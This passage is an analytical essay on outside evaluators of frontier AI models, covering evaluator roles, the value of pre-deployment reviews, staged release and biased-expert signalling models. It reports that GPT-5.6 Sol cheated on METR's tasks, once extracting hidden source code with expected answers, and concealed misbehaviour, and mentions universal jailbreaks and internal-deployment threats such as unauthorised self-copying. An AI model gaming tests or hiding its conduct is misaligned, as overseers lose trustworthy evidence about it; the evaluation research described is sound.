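# Third-party evaluators as informed intermediaries in AI deployment decisions

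## What does an outside evaluator do in a decision to deploy an AI model?

A third-party evaluator of AI models is an expert organisation, separate from a model's developer, that tests the model or examines the developer's argument that it is safe, and then reports its conclusions. The practice is young. The nonprofit METR's list of its own model evaluations starts with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. In NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

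The developer is the company that built the model. Deployment means releasing the model to customers or the public, or using it inside the developer's own organisation. The deciding body is whoever has the power to deploy the model or hold it back, usually the developer's leadership and sometimes a regulator or a customer. "Bias" has a narrow sense, taken from economic models of advice, of the difference between the action the evaluator would prefer and the action the deciding body would prefer if both had the same facts. Suppose both put the chance of a serious accident at 5%. If the developer would release the model at that level of risk and the evaluator would wait, the evaluator is biased relative to the developer, though neither has said anything untrue.

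Six evaluators come up most often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially in software and AI research. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models going back to August 2024. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Both have tested OpenAI's systems under what OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*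 calls testing partnerships.

### From the developer's tests to the release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages in the decision to deploy a model. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators may take part in either stage.

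OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, is a fairly typical case. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which has a High level and a Critical level above it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the testing report published at launch, the company treated Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It placed Sol below High in AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up AI research. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI also used 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack patterns that get a model past its safeguards on many different requests.

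METR worked on the self-improvement question. According to its report on Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI gave it remote access to both the final version of the model and a "railfree" variant, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a technical set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then began its standard measurement, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

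Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond what the task set can reliably measure. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

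METR still concluded, based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far beyond existing models, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. METR's evaluation more or less failed, and its assessment rested on other evidence, some of it from the developer. The assessment also supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's, since OpenAI put Sol below High and METR concluded only that Sol fell short of Critical.

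Other evaluators studied different questions. Apollo Research compared Sol with earlier models and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. UK AISI tested Sol's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning.

OpenAI opened Sol to a small group on June 26, 2026, the day METR's report appeared, so outside readers got METR's opinion and OpenAI's decision at the same time. OpenAI explained in the preview's system card that the US government had requested the restriction after seeing the models and launch plans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, counted about 20 partners and described them as approved by Washington, whereas OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making such a process the default, arguing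 that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Broad release followed on July 9.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the release decision. Besides restricting access, a developer that dislikes the results can postpone the release or release the model widely with stronger protections. Anthropic chose wide release with stronger protections for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It kept the expanded biological safeguards from earlier models and, according to its *System Card* (2026), temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to stop its filters from blocking harmless requests.

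Developers often deploy a model internally before they decide whether to release it, though. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A misaligned model used inside the company might run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before a launch. Outside evaluations have started to happen earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than timed to product launches. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside assessments would extend to training and internal deployment, as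 Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported. In November it signed up its first embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

### Two gaps in knowledge

An outside evaluator can help when a model's developer does not know something about the model, or when only the developer knows it, but the evaluator's job is different in each case.

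When the developer lacks knowledge, the evaluator acts as an adviser. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts tested the model's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious queries OpenAI had given them. They used OpenAI's own coding tool to build the software that strengthened the attack. A private memo is enough for this purpose, since the developer both needs the information and makes the decision. The developer has more staff, more computing power and much longer experience with the model than any outsider, so it is not obvious why it should need such advice. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the developer's longer experience, but says outsiders bring different methods, and sometimes expertise or data that the developer lacks, particularly in highly specialised or classified areas. That seems right for a virologist or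 a government cyber team, but less clearly right for an outside group that runs tests much like the developer's own.

An outside evaluator acts as an informed intermediary when the developer has knowledge about a model that others lack. The evaluator learns what they cannot see for themselves and gives them a judgment they can act on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot assess its quality directly and have to rely on published scores instead. In the paper's account, regulators cannot observe capabilities directly either and have to rely on public signals, incident reports and press coverage.

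An outside evaluator can review a developer's safety argument using material that the public cannot see, and then publish its opinion. METR (2026) did this with an argument in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy were no longer informative because the model scored near the top of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that the argument therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, whom readers outside Anthropic have no way to question.

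Publication matters far more here than it does for an adviser, because an intermediary whose audience never gets the judgment, or has no reason to believe it, has achieved nothing. The report on Sol did both jobs, unequally well. OpenAI could take from it whatever it found useful about cheating. The public learned that the model had concealed misbehaviour, partly from incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to METR, but METR itself cautioned readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. (METR added that OpenAI's review had not altered any conclusion.)

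An evaluator's bias also depends on its role. An evaluator that wants exactly what the developer wants is unbiased as the developer's adviser, but it is considerably biased as the public's intermediary if the public would rather wait in cases where the developer would release.

### Three forms of outside work

OpenAI uses the results of outside assessments as evidence in its deployment decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts these assessments into three forms.

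In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a capability. OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Evaluators got early versions of the model. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested it with and without its safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do.

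In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests and outsiders check how they were done. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download and retrain. To find out whether a malicious person could retrain the model into something dangerous, OpenAI did the retraining itself, which took equipment and skills that few organisations outside the large AI companies have. Assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results and sent recommendations. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

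Probing by subject experts is closer to a structured consultation. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited biology specialists to test their own scenarios on versions of the models that answer any request, including harmful ones. The specialists scored how much each model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models gave usable help at each step or only tidy summaries, a difference that a fixed set of questions tends to miss.

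The Frontier Model Forum's categories match these fairly well. They are robustness (testing a claim by other methods), confirmation (checking the developer's work) and supplementation (adding expertise or capacity that the developer lacks). Supplementation is almost entirely advice. Confirmation gives the developer the least new information, at least when its own work was sound, and is most useful to outsiders who would otherwise have to trust that work.

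### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

An outside evaluator examines what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether an argument about its safety is sound. An auditor, by contrast, checks whether a company did what it promised or was obliged to do. In September 2026 METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's November agreements have the same limit. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even a good evaluator would not fully answer that complaint, because it concerns the lack of an auditor. An evaluator's report cannot serve as a safety certificate either. UK AISI judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier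 AI systems* that the science was too immature for anyone to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

A regulator can require tests, demand disclosure or order a product off the market, whereas an evaluator works with whatever access the developer agrees to give. NPR found in September 2026 that no law required developers to use third-party evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so. A government body can also act as an evaluator, as UK AISI and CAISI do when they test a model by agreement.

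Two episodes from 2026 suggest how an outside evaluator's role differs from a government's. In February, Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model. In June, the US government issued a directive to Anthropic, and the company suspended all access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

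## When is an outside opinion worth its cost and delay?

Outside review costs money and time, and a developer can usually go ahead without it, as Anthropic did when Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. The standard measure of a review's value in decision theory is the expected payoff of deciding after the review minus the expected payoff of deciding now. This difference is the most anyone should pay for the review, and it is zero if the deciding body would do the same thing whatever the result.

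Ronald Howard set out the method in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company bidding for a contract does not know what the job will cost it (anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely) or what the lowest rival bid will be (anything from 0 to 2, likewise). Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low to be profitable. Knowing its own cost only lets it adjust its bid a little.

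No study can be more informative than a clairvoyant, so these figures are the most the company should spend on research. It should not pay cost accountants more than 1/96, no matter how uncertain it is about its costs. Howard noted that the method also covers imperfect sources, including incompetent and dishonest ones.

### The release example

Suppose that releasing a model gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is hazardous, and that holding it back gives 0. If the chance of hazard is p, the expected value of release is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The deciding body puts the chance at 5%. Without a review, it would release the model, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

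An evaluator offers a test that flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be hazardous and 950 safe. The test would flag 40 of the hazardous models and 95 of the safe ones, so 40 of the 135 flagged models, or 29.6%, would be hazardous. Of the 865 that pass, 10 would be hazardous, or 1.2%. The deciding body should therefore hold the model back after a flag and release it after a pass, which brings the expected payoff to 0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.55.

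The review is worth 3.05, because acting on flags averts an expected loss of 4 and gives up an expected gain of 0.95 on safe models. Fees and losses from delay should therefore total no more than 3.05. If each week of delay loses 0.5, even a free review should take no more than about six weeks. A perfect test would be worth 5.0, so no evaluator could justify fees and delay losses above that.

These calculations assume that the evaluator reports its result honestly, which an evaluator with different aims might not do. They also assume that the deciding body cares only about average outcomes. For a body that dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility from the buying price, which is the most the body should pay for the information. The paper advises against using the rise in expected utility to compare across problems when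 attitudes to risk matter.

A test that catches most hazardous models is still worthless if its results wouldn't change the decision. To change the decision, a flag has to raise the chance of hazard from 5% to above 9.1%, or in odds, from 1 to 19 to above 1 to 10. A flag must therefore be more than 1.9 times as likely for a hazardous model as for a safe one. In the example, it is 8 times as likely. If a test flags 80% of hazardous models and half of the safe ones, the ratio is only 1.6. A flag then raises the chance of hazard only to 7.8%, and the deciding body still releases the model.

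A pass needs the same care. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety evaluations are informative, and that the useful question is which claims they establish. In the example, a pass leaves a 1.2% chance of hazard only because the deciding body started at 5%. If it had started at 30%, the same pass would leave 8.7%, barely low enough for release.

Judging whether a result would change the decision is easier before anyone has seen the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it, and to set the danger threshold at the design stage instead of arguing about it afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation reports state which outcomes lead to which actions, such as stopping a launch or adding safeguards. If a developer cannot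 name a result that would make it delay deployment, the test has little use as advice, though customers or a regulator might still act on the result.

### When the developer bears only part of the harm

Suppose next that the developer would suffer only 20 of the 100 in harm and other people would suffer the rest. Releasing now is worthwhile for the developer as long as the chance of hazard is below one third. A flag raises the chance to only 29.6%, so the developer releases the model whether or not the review flags it, and the review is worth nothing to the developer.

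The same review is worth 3.05 to society, but only if the decision-maker counts the full 100. If the developer commissions the review, reads it and releases the system whatever it finds, society gets nothing from it either. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this for companies that monitor AI systems already in use. If repairs cannot depend on what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has no gross value, and its net value is minus its cost.

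With this test, the developer would hold back after a flag only if it bore at least 23.75 of the harm. A more accurate test would help. If the evaluator cut false flags from 10% to 8%, a developer that bears 20 of the harm would have just enough reason to hold back after a flag. The review would then be worth 3.24 to society but only 0.04 to the developer, so the developer would pay very little for the better test.

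Liability can close some of this gap, because it makes the developer pay for more of the harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that earns the same whether its product turns out good or bad. Left alone, the firm introduces the product at once and never withdraws it. Making the firm pay for all the harm gives it the right incentives if it also captures all the benefit. If much of the benefit goes to others, full liability makes the firm too cautious, and it may abandon products worth having. This problem probably applies to AI models, since their users get a good part of the benefit.

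### Which decisions merit a review

The test in the release example is worth different amounts depending on what the deciding body believed beforehand.

| Chance of hazard before the test | Decision without the test | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 3.05 |
| 9.1% | Either | 6.36 |
| 20% | Hold back | 3.20 |
| 40% | Hold back | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the decision is close, and has no value below about 1.2% or above about 31%. At 20%, its benefit comes from passes, which let the deciding body release a model it would otherwise have shelved. Developers that see outside review only as an obstacle tend to overlook this benefit.

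Higher stakes usually make a review more valuable. If both the gain and the loss are ten times as large, the review in the example is worth 30.5, and the evaluator's fee is unlikely to grow as fast. If only the loss grows, the review can become more valuable or worthless. With a loss of 200, the deciding body would hold back by default, and the test would be worth 6.55. With a loss of 1,000, release is worthwhile only if the chance of hazard is below 1%, but that chance is still 1.2% after a pass. The deciding body would hold back whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. For a possible catastrophe, a moderately good test may be no use to anyone who takes the harm seriously, and the money would be better spent on a much more accurate one.

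The case for outside review before deployment is stronger when harm would be hard to reverse, because the deciding body cannot count on correcting a mistake later. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) include severity and reversibility among their criteria for deciding which systems need independent verification, along with how autonomously the system acts, who is affected, and whether existing oversight can assess it. They apply the criteria to a particular use of a model, so the same model might need independent verification if an employer screens job applicants with it, but not if staff use it to draft emails. They think the developer's own testing is enough in some cases.

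The value of an outside review also depends on how much it adds to what the developer already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies AI advice to people, argues that advice should usually be judged by its joint value with the decider's own information, not by its value alone. In the release example, suppose the 5% already takes into account a clean result from the developer's own tests. The 80% detection rate then has to mean 80% of the hazardous models that those tests missed. An outside team with similar tests will miss many of the same models. If it catches only 20% of them and still flags 10% of safe models, its review is worth 0.05.

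Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller, sometimes much smaller, number of independent ones. If ten equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, their average is as precise as that of about 1.8 independent estimates, and adding more estimates of that kind would never raise this number above 2. A developer that has already hired two evaluators with standard test suites would probably learn more from a virologist, or from a team that looks inside the model, than from a third evaluator of the same kind.

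### When to review

Before training, there is no model to test, so an evaluator can only judge the developer's plans and forecasts, which are likely to be weak evidence about hazard. Still, some choices are easy to change only at this point. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that data on a deployed system's failures, and on how much and in what conditions people used it, may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. An early review of what the developer intends to record can therefore make every later review more informative. Once training is under way, an evaluator can test the partly trained model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests running evaluations during training as well as after it, to find threats sooner.

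Apollo Research objects that testing only at launch comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, which favours a review before internal use. Suppose the harm of 100 in the release example includes 40 that would occur while the developer's own staff use the model. A review just before public release could prevent only the other 60, and would be worth 1.45 instead of 3.05. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want embedded evaluators to look first at how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

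Review just before release lets the evaluator test the finished model together with its safeguards. It suits harms that require outside users, such as criminal misuse. But delay tends to cost the most at this stage, since customers are waiting and competitors may be about to launch. If the evaluator could have found the same problem two months earlier, the developer bears that cost without learning anything extra.

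Systems also change after release, so a review goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito derive that if each review is fairly precise, the best interval between reviews is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of a review, κ measures the loss from being uncertain about the system, and q is how fast the system drifts. Reviews should happen half as often if they cost four times as much or if the system drifts a quarter as fast.

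They also estimated the drift of one real system, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability shifted even between logged software updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast based on old scores was as large as the biggest change associated with any update. The estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden jumps. An interviewing agent is also very different from a frontier model in a research lab, so the five-week figure can't be assumed to apply to such a model.

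Current proposals mostly use longer intervals. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and that the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require an assessment every six months. They would also have evaluators look again whenever the developer deploys an updated version, which seems sensible because an update can matter more than several months without one.

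Repeated reviews are hard to compare if the reviewers change. Two of micro1's reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when scoring the same batches, which is more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores flattened and hid the improvement. A deciding body that switches evaluators between reports could be misled in the same way, unless the old and new evaluators both assess at least one version.

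### Learning by releasing in stages

Some facts about a model become clear only when people use it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse a regulator that can block an activity in advance, or allow it, see what happens and order the firm to undo it at a cost. The regulator should block in advance only if the expected effect is harmful and undoing the activity would cost more than a threshold. That threshold rises with the spread of possible outcomes and with the length of time over which the regulator could use what it learns. More uncertainty can therefore be a reason to allow an activity, provided that undoing it later costs little.

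A staged release applies this idea on a smaller scale. In the release example, suppose the developer first gives the model to a group that accounts for 5% of the eventual gains and losses, that this trial always reveals whether the model is hazardous, and that withdrawing the model is free. The expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, compared with 7.55 from the outside test. The trial would be worthwhile even if the outside test flagged the model, raising the chance of hazard to 29.6%. Because the developer would run the trial whether the outside test gave a flag or a pass, the test would be worth nothing.

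A lot depends on those assumptions. The outside test is the better choice if the trial reveals a hazardous model less than about 64% of the time, or if the trial is perfect but withdrawal costs more than 34. Withdrawal is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights, but a developer that offers the model only through a hosted service can update or shut down every copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore describes a staged approach in which developers start with a hosted service and publish the weights only when they are confident that the systemic risk is minimal.

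Early users also tend to reveal little about misuse. A restricted preview like that of GPT-5.6 Sol could expose ordinary faults, but trusted partners are unlikely to use the model as criminals would. Deliberate outside testing still looks like the better way to learn about misuse and about rare disasters that a short trial is unlikely to produce.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that the US defence department and intelligence agencies move from laboratory tests to operational ones in small steps, and that they repeat tests for scheming in realistic settings where the model has the opportunity and incentive to scheme.

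A limited release can also reduce harm directly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the choice between giving a new AI model to everyone and giving it first to defenders, who use it to find and repair software weaknesses while attackers still have the previous generation. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, not on its absolute capability. The paper applies this analysis to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview.

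Staged release, like outside review, works only if somebody acts on the bad news. The unregulated firm that Henry and colleagues describe never withdraws its product, however much it learns. Ottaviani and Wickelgren add that a firm may deliberately make withdrawal more expensive. Their example is Facebook, which began to integrate WhatsApp with its other services so that a forced separation would cost more. An AI developer could get a similar effect by encouraging customers to build their products around a model during the trial.

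### When advice displaces the deciding body's own enquiry

The calculations so far take the deciding body's own knowledge as given. In practice, the body chooses how much to investigate, and it may investigate less once an outsider has reported. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that advice can make decisions worse for this reason, even when the advice is accurate and the decider is perfectly rational. The paper is about AI advice to people, but its model treats advice as a signal of known reliability that arrives before the decider chooses how much more to investigate, so the result should also apply to an evaluator's report.

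The model belongs to the theory of rational inattention, which treats attention as costly and assumes people ration it sensibly. The decision-maker weighs the benefit of further enquiry against its cost, which depends on how much uncertainty the enquiry is expected to remove. Chen and colleagues judge the quality of the final decision separately from the cost of reaching it.

If there are only two possible states of the world, such as safe and hazardous, they prove that advice never lowers the average quality of the decision. The release example is therefore immune. Three states are enough for trouble, as their example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient shows:

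- With a 30% chance, the patient is at low risk, and treatment gains 1.
- With a 60% chance, the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful, and treatment loses 3.
- With a 10% chance, the patient is severely ill, and treatment gains 3.

Without advice, the doctor orders tests that cost 0.244, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average. If an adviser identifies every severe case, free of charge and without error, the doctor treats those patients at once. Treatment is twice as likely to harm the remaining patients as to help them, and further tests no longer seem worth their cost, so the doctor treats none of them. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is still better off overall, because the saving on tests is larger than the loss in decision quality. That loss falls on low-risk patients whom the doctor would have treated after testing.

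A developer could be in the doctor's position. It pays for its own tests, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on others, so the public should care about the quality of the decision, not the developer's savings. A model can also be hazardous in several ways, so a reassuring outside report on cyber misuse might lead a developer to cancel broad internal testing that would have found a biological risk. Chen and colleagues provide a theorem and worked examples, but no data on how often developers or anyone else behave like this.

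The theory also limits when advice can do harm. When the task is to sort cases into categories and all correct answers are equally valuable, advice does no harm under the standard cost of enquiry, which measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. When the values differ, advice can do harm only if there are at least four categories. In one such example, advice draws attention towards a routine category and away from three important ones, but it lowers the quality of decisions by only about 0.6%.

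Better advice may not solve the problem, because wherever harmful advice is possible, Chen and colleagues can construct a path from no information to full information along which the quality of decisions first falls and then rises. They recommend that auditors of AI advice track follow-up testing and checking as well as final choices. A deciding body could also commit to a programme of internal tests before the evaluator reports and finish it whatever the report says, though it would then run some tests that the report had made unnecessary.

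## How much can an expert with different aims tell the deciding body?

The release example assumed an honest evaluator. An evaluator whose threshold for release differs from the deciding body's has a reason to slant its report, and a deciding body that knows this has a reason to discount it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information still gets through when the advice is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to give, cannot be checked and binds nobody.

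In the version that most later papers use, the expert knows a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and the deciding body knows only that every value is equally likely. For an AI model, the state could be the strength of the safeguards that the model needs. The expert sends a message, and the deciding body then chooses an action, here the strength of the safeguards it will impose. The deciding body's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The expert always wants safeguards that are stronger than the model needs by a fixed amount b, called the bias, so the expert's loss is the squared distance between the action and the sum of the state and b. Both sides know b.

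Full honesty cannot last under these conditions. Suppose b is 0.05 and the deciding body believes any number it hears. An expert that sees 0.40 wants an action of 0.45, so it reports 0.45. A deciding body that understands this subtracts 0.05, so the expert has to report 0.50 to get 0.45. The exaggeration and the correction keep growing until the reported numbers are uninformative.

Vaguer messages can stop this by making exaggeration risky. If the expert can say only "low", "middle" or "high", exaggerating by one step may push the action further than even the expert wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own part alone), the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct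 one.

### How long the ranges must be

The lengths of the ranges follow from one condition, which Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives step by step for students. When the deciding body hears a range, its best action is the midpoint. Now take a state that lies exactly on the boundary a between two ranges, the lower one of length s and the upper one of length t. The two messages lead to the actions a − s/2 and a + t/2. The expert must be indifferent between them, since otherwise an expert just to one side of the boundary would send the wrong message. It is indifferent only if its ideal action, a + b, is halfway between the two:

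a + b = a + (t − s)/4, so t = s + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Because L must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits how large N can be.

With b = 0.05, three ranges are possible (the left side is 0.6) but four are not (it would be 1.2). The boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the deciding body chooses 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 depending on the message. An expert who sees 0.12 wants the body to choose 0.17. The honest message leads it to choose 0.067, which is 0.103 too low, and the next message up leads it to choose 0.3, which is 0.13 too high, so the expert tells the truth. The deciding body's expected loss is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if it always chose 0.5 without advice.

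| Bias | Most ranges possible | Shortest range | Longest range | Deciding body's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the expert conveys no information. Even at a bias of 0.01, one of the ranges the expert can report is about 26 times as wide as the bias. The bias hurts the expert too, because it makes decisions cruder without raising safeguards, on average, above the level the deciding body would want. At a bias of 0.05, the expert's expected loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the truth.

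The short ranges are at the low end, where the expert is speaking against its leaning. A cautious evaluator's reassurances are therefore more precise than its alarms. The opposite is true of an evaluator that leans towards release, so its alarms deserve closer attention than its reassurances.

The two sides may not reach the most informative equilibrium. Dean points out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the expert talks at random and the deciding body ignores it. Crawford and Sobel expect better because, before the expert learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. The choice of words doesn't matter, and Dean notes that the names of football teams would do. When Apollo Research reported no evidence of a "substantially" higher risk of catastrophic scheming in GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could take from the phrase only the meaning they had learned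 to attach to it.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that the expert gets its knowledge for free. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), the expert has to pay for information, which it gathers out of the deciding body's sight, and it can always pay less to learn less. It then reports everything it learns, because it would not have paid for a detail it planned to withhold. An evaluator like this would report all its findings, but its bias would affect which tests it chose not to run. For a small organisation with a tight budget, that seems a more realistic worry than outright concealment.

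### Release or hold

Safeguards can be more or less strict, but sometimes the deciding body can only release the model or hold it back. Suppose for simplicity that releasing the model gains 7 if it is safe and loses 3 if it is hazardous. The deciding body then wants to hold it back only if the chance of hazard is above 0.7. An evaluator knows this chance, but the deciding body considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Without advice, the deciding body treats the chance as 0.5 and releases the model, for an expected payoff of 2.

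Suppose the evaluator would hold back any model with a chance of hazard above 0.3. When it says "hold", the deciding body learns only that the chance is between 0.3 and 1, which averages 0.65. That is below the deciding body's threshold of 0.7, so the deciding body releases the model anyway. A more emphatic "hold" wouldn't help, because the evaluator would use it every time the chance exceeded 0.3. If the evaluator's threshold were 0.5, "hold" would imply an average of 0.75, and the deciding body would follow it. The deciding body follows "hold" only if the evaluator's threshold is at least 0.4.

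If the deciding body follows the evaluator whose threshold is 0.5, it gets 2.25 on average, compared with 2.45 from an evaluator with exactly the same aims. The difference arises because the body holds back models with a chance of hazard between 0.5 and 0.7, which it would have released if it had seen the figures itself. Following the evaluator whose threshold is 0.3 would give it 1.65, which is worse than having no evaluator. With only two options, bias shifts the decision toward the expert's preference, whereas in the version with ranges it reduces the information the body gets but doesn't change the average action.

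Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove general results about advice from a biased expert on projects of uncertain quality. One example is a loan officer who earns a reward for each completed loan. The expert needs only two messages, "accept" and "reject", because any equilibrium with more messages gives the same payoffs as one with these two. If the deciding body would reject without advice and the expert leans towards accepting, the body follows an "accept" only when the bias is small. If the body would accept without advice, it always follows this expert, because a "reject" from someone who leans towards accepting is strong evidence against the project.

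In the release example, release is worthwhile for the deciding body only if the chance of hazard is below 1/11. If the body considered every chance of hazard equally likely, it would hold back by default. An evaluator's recommendation to release would persuade it only if the evaluator's own cutoff for release were below 2/11 (about 18%), twice the deciding body's. A recommendation to release from an evaluator more cautious than the deciding body would always persuade it.

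### Advice from several experts

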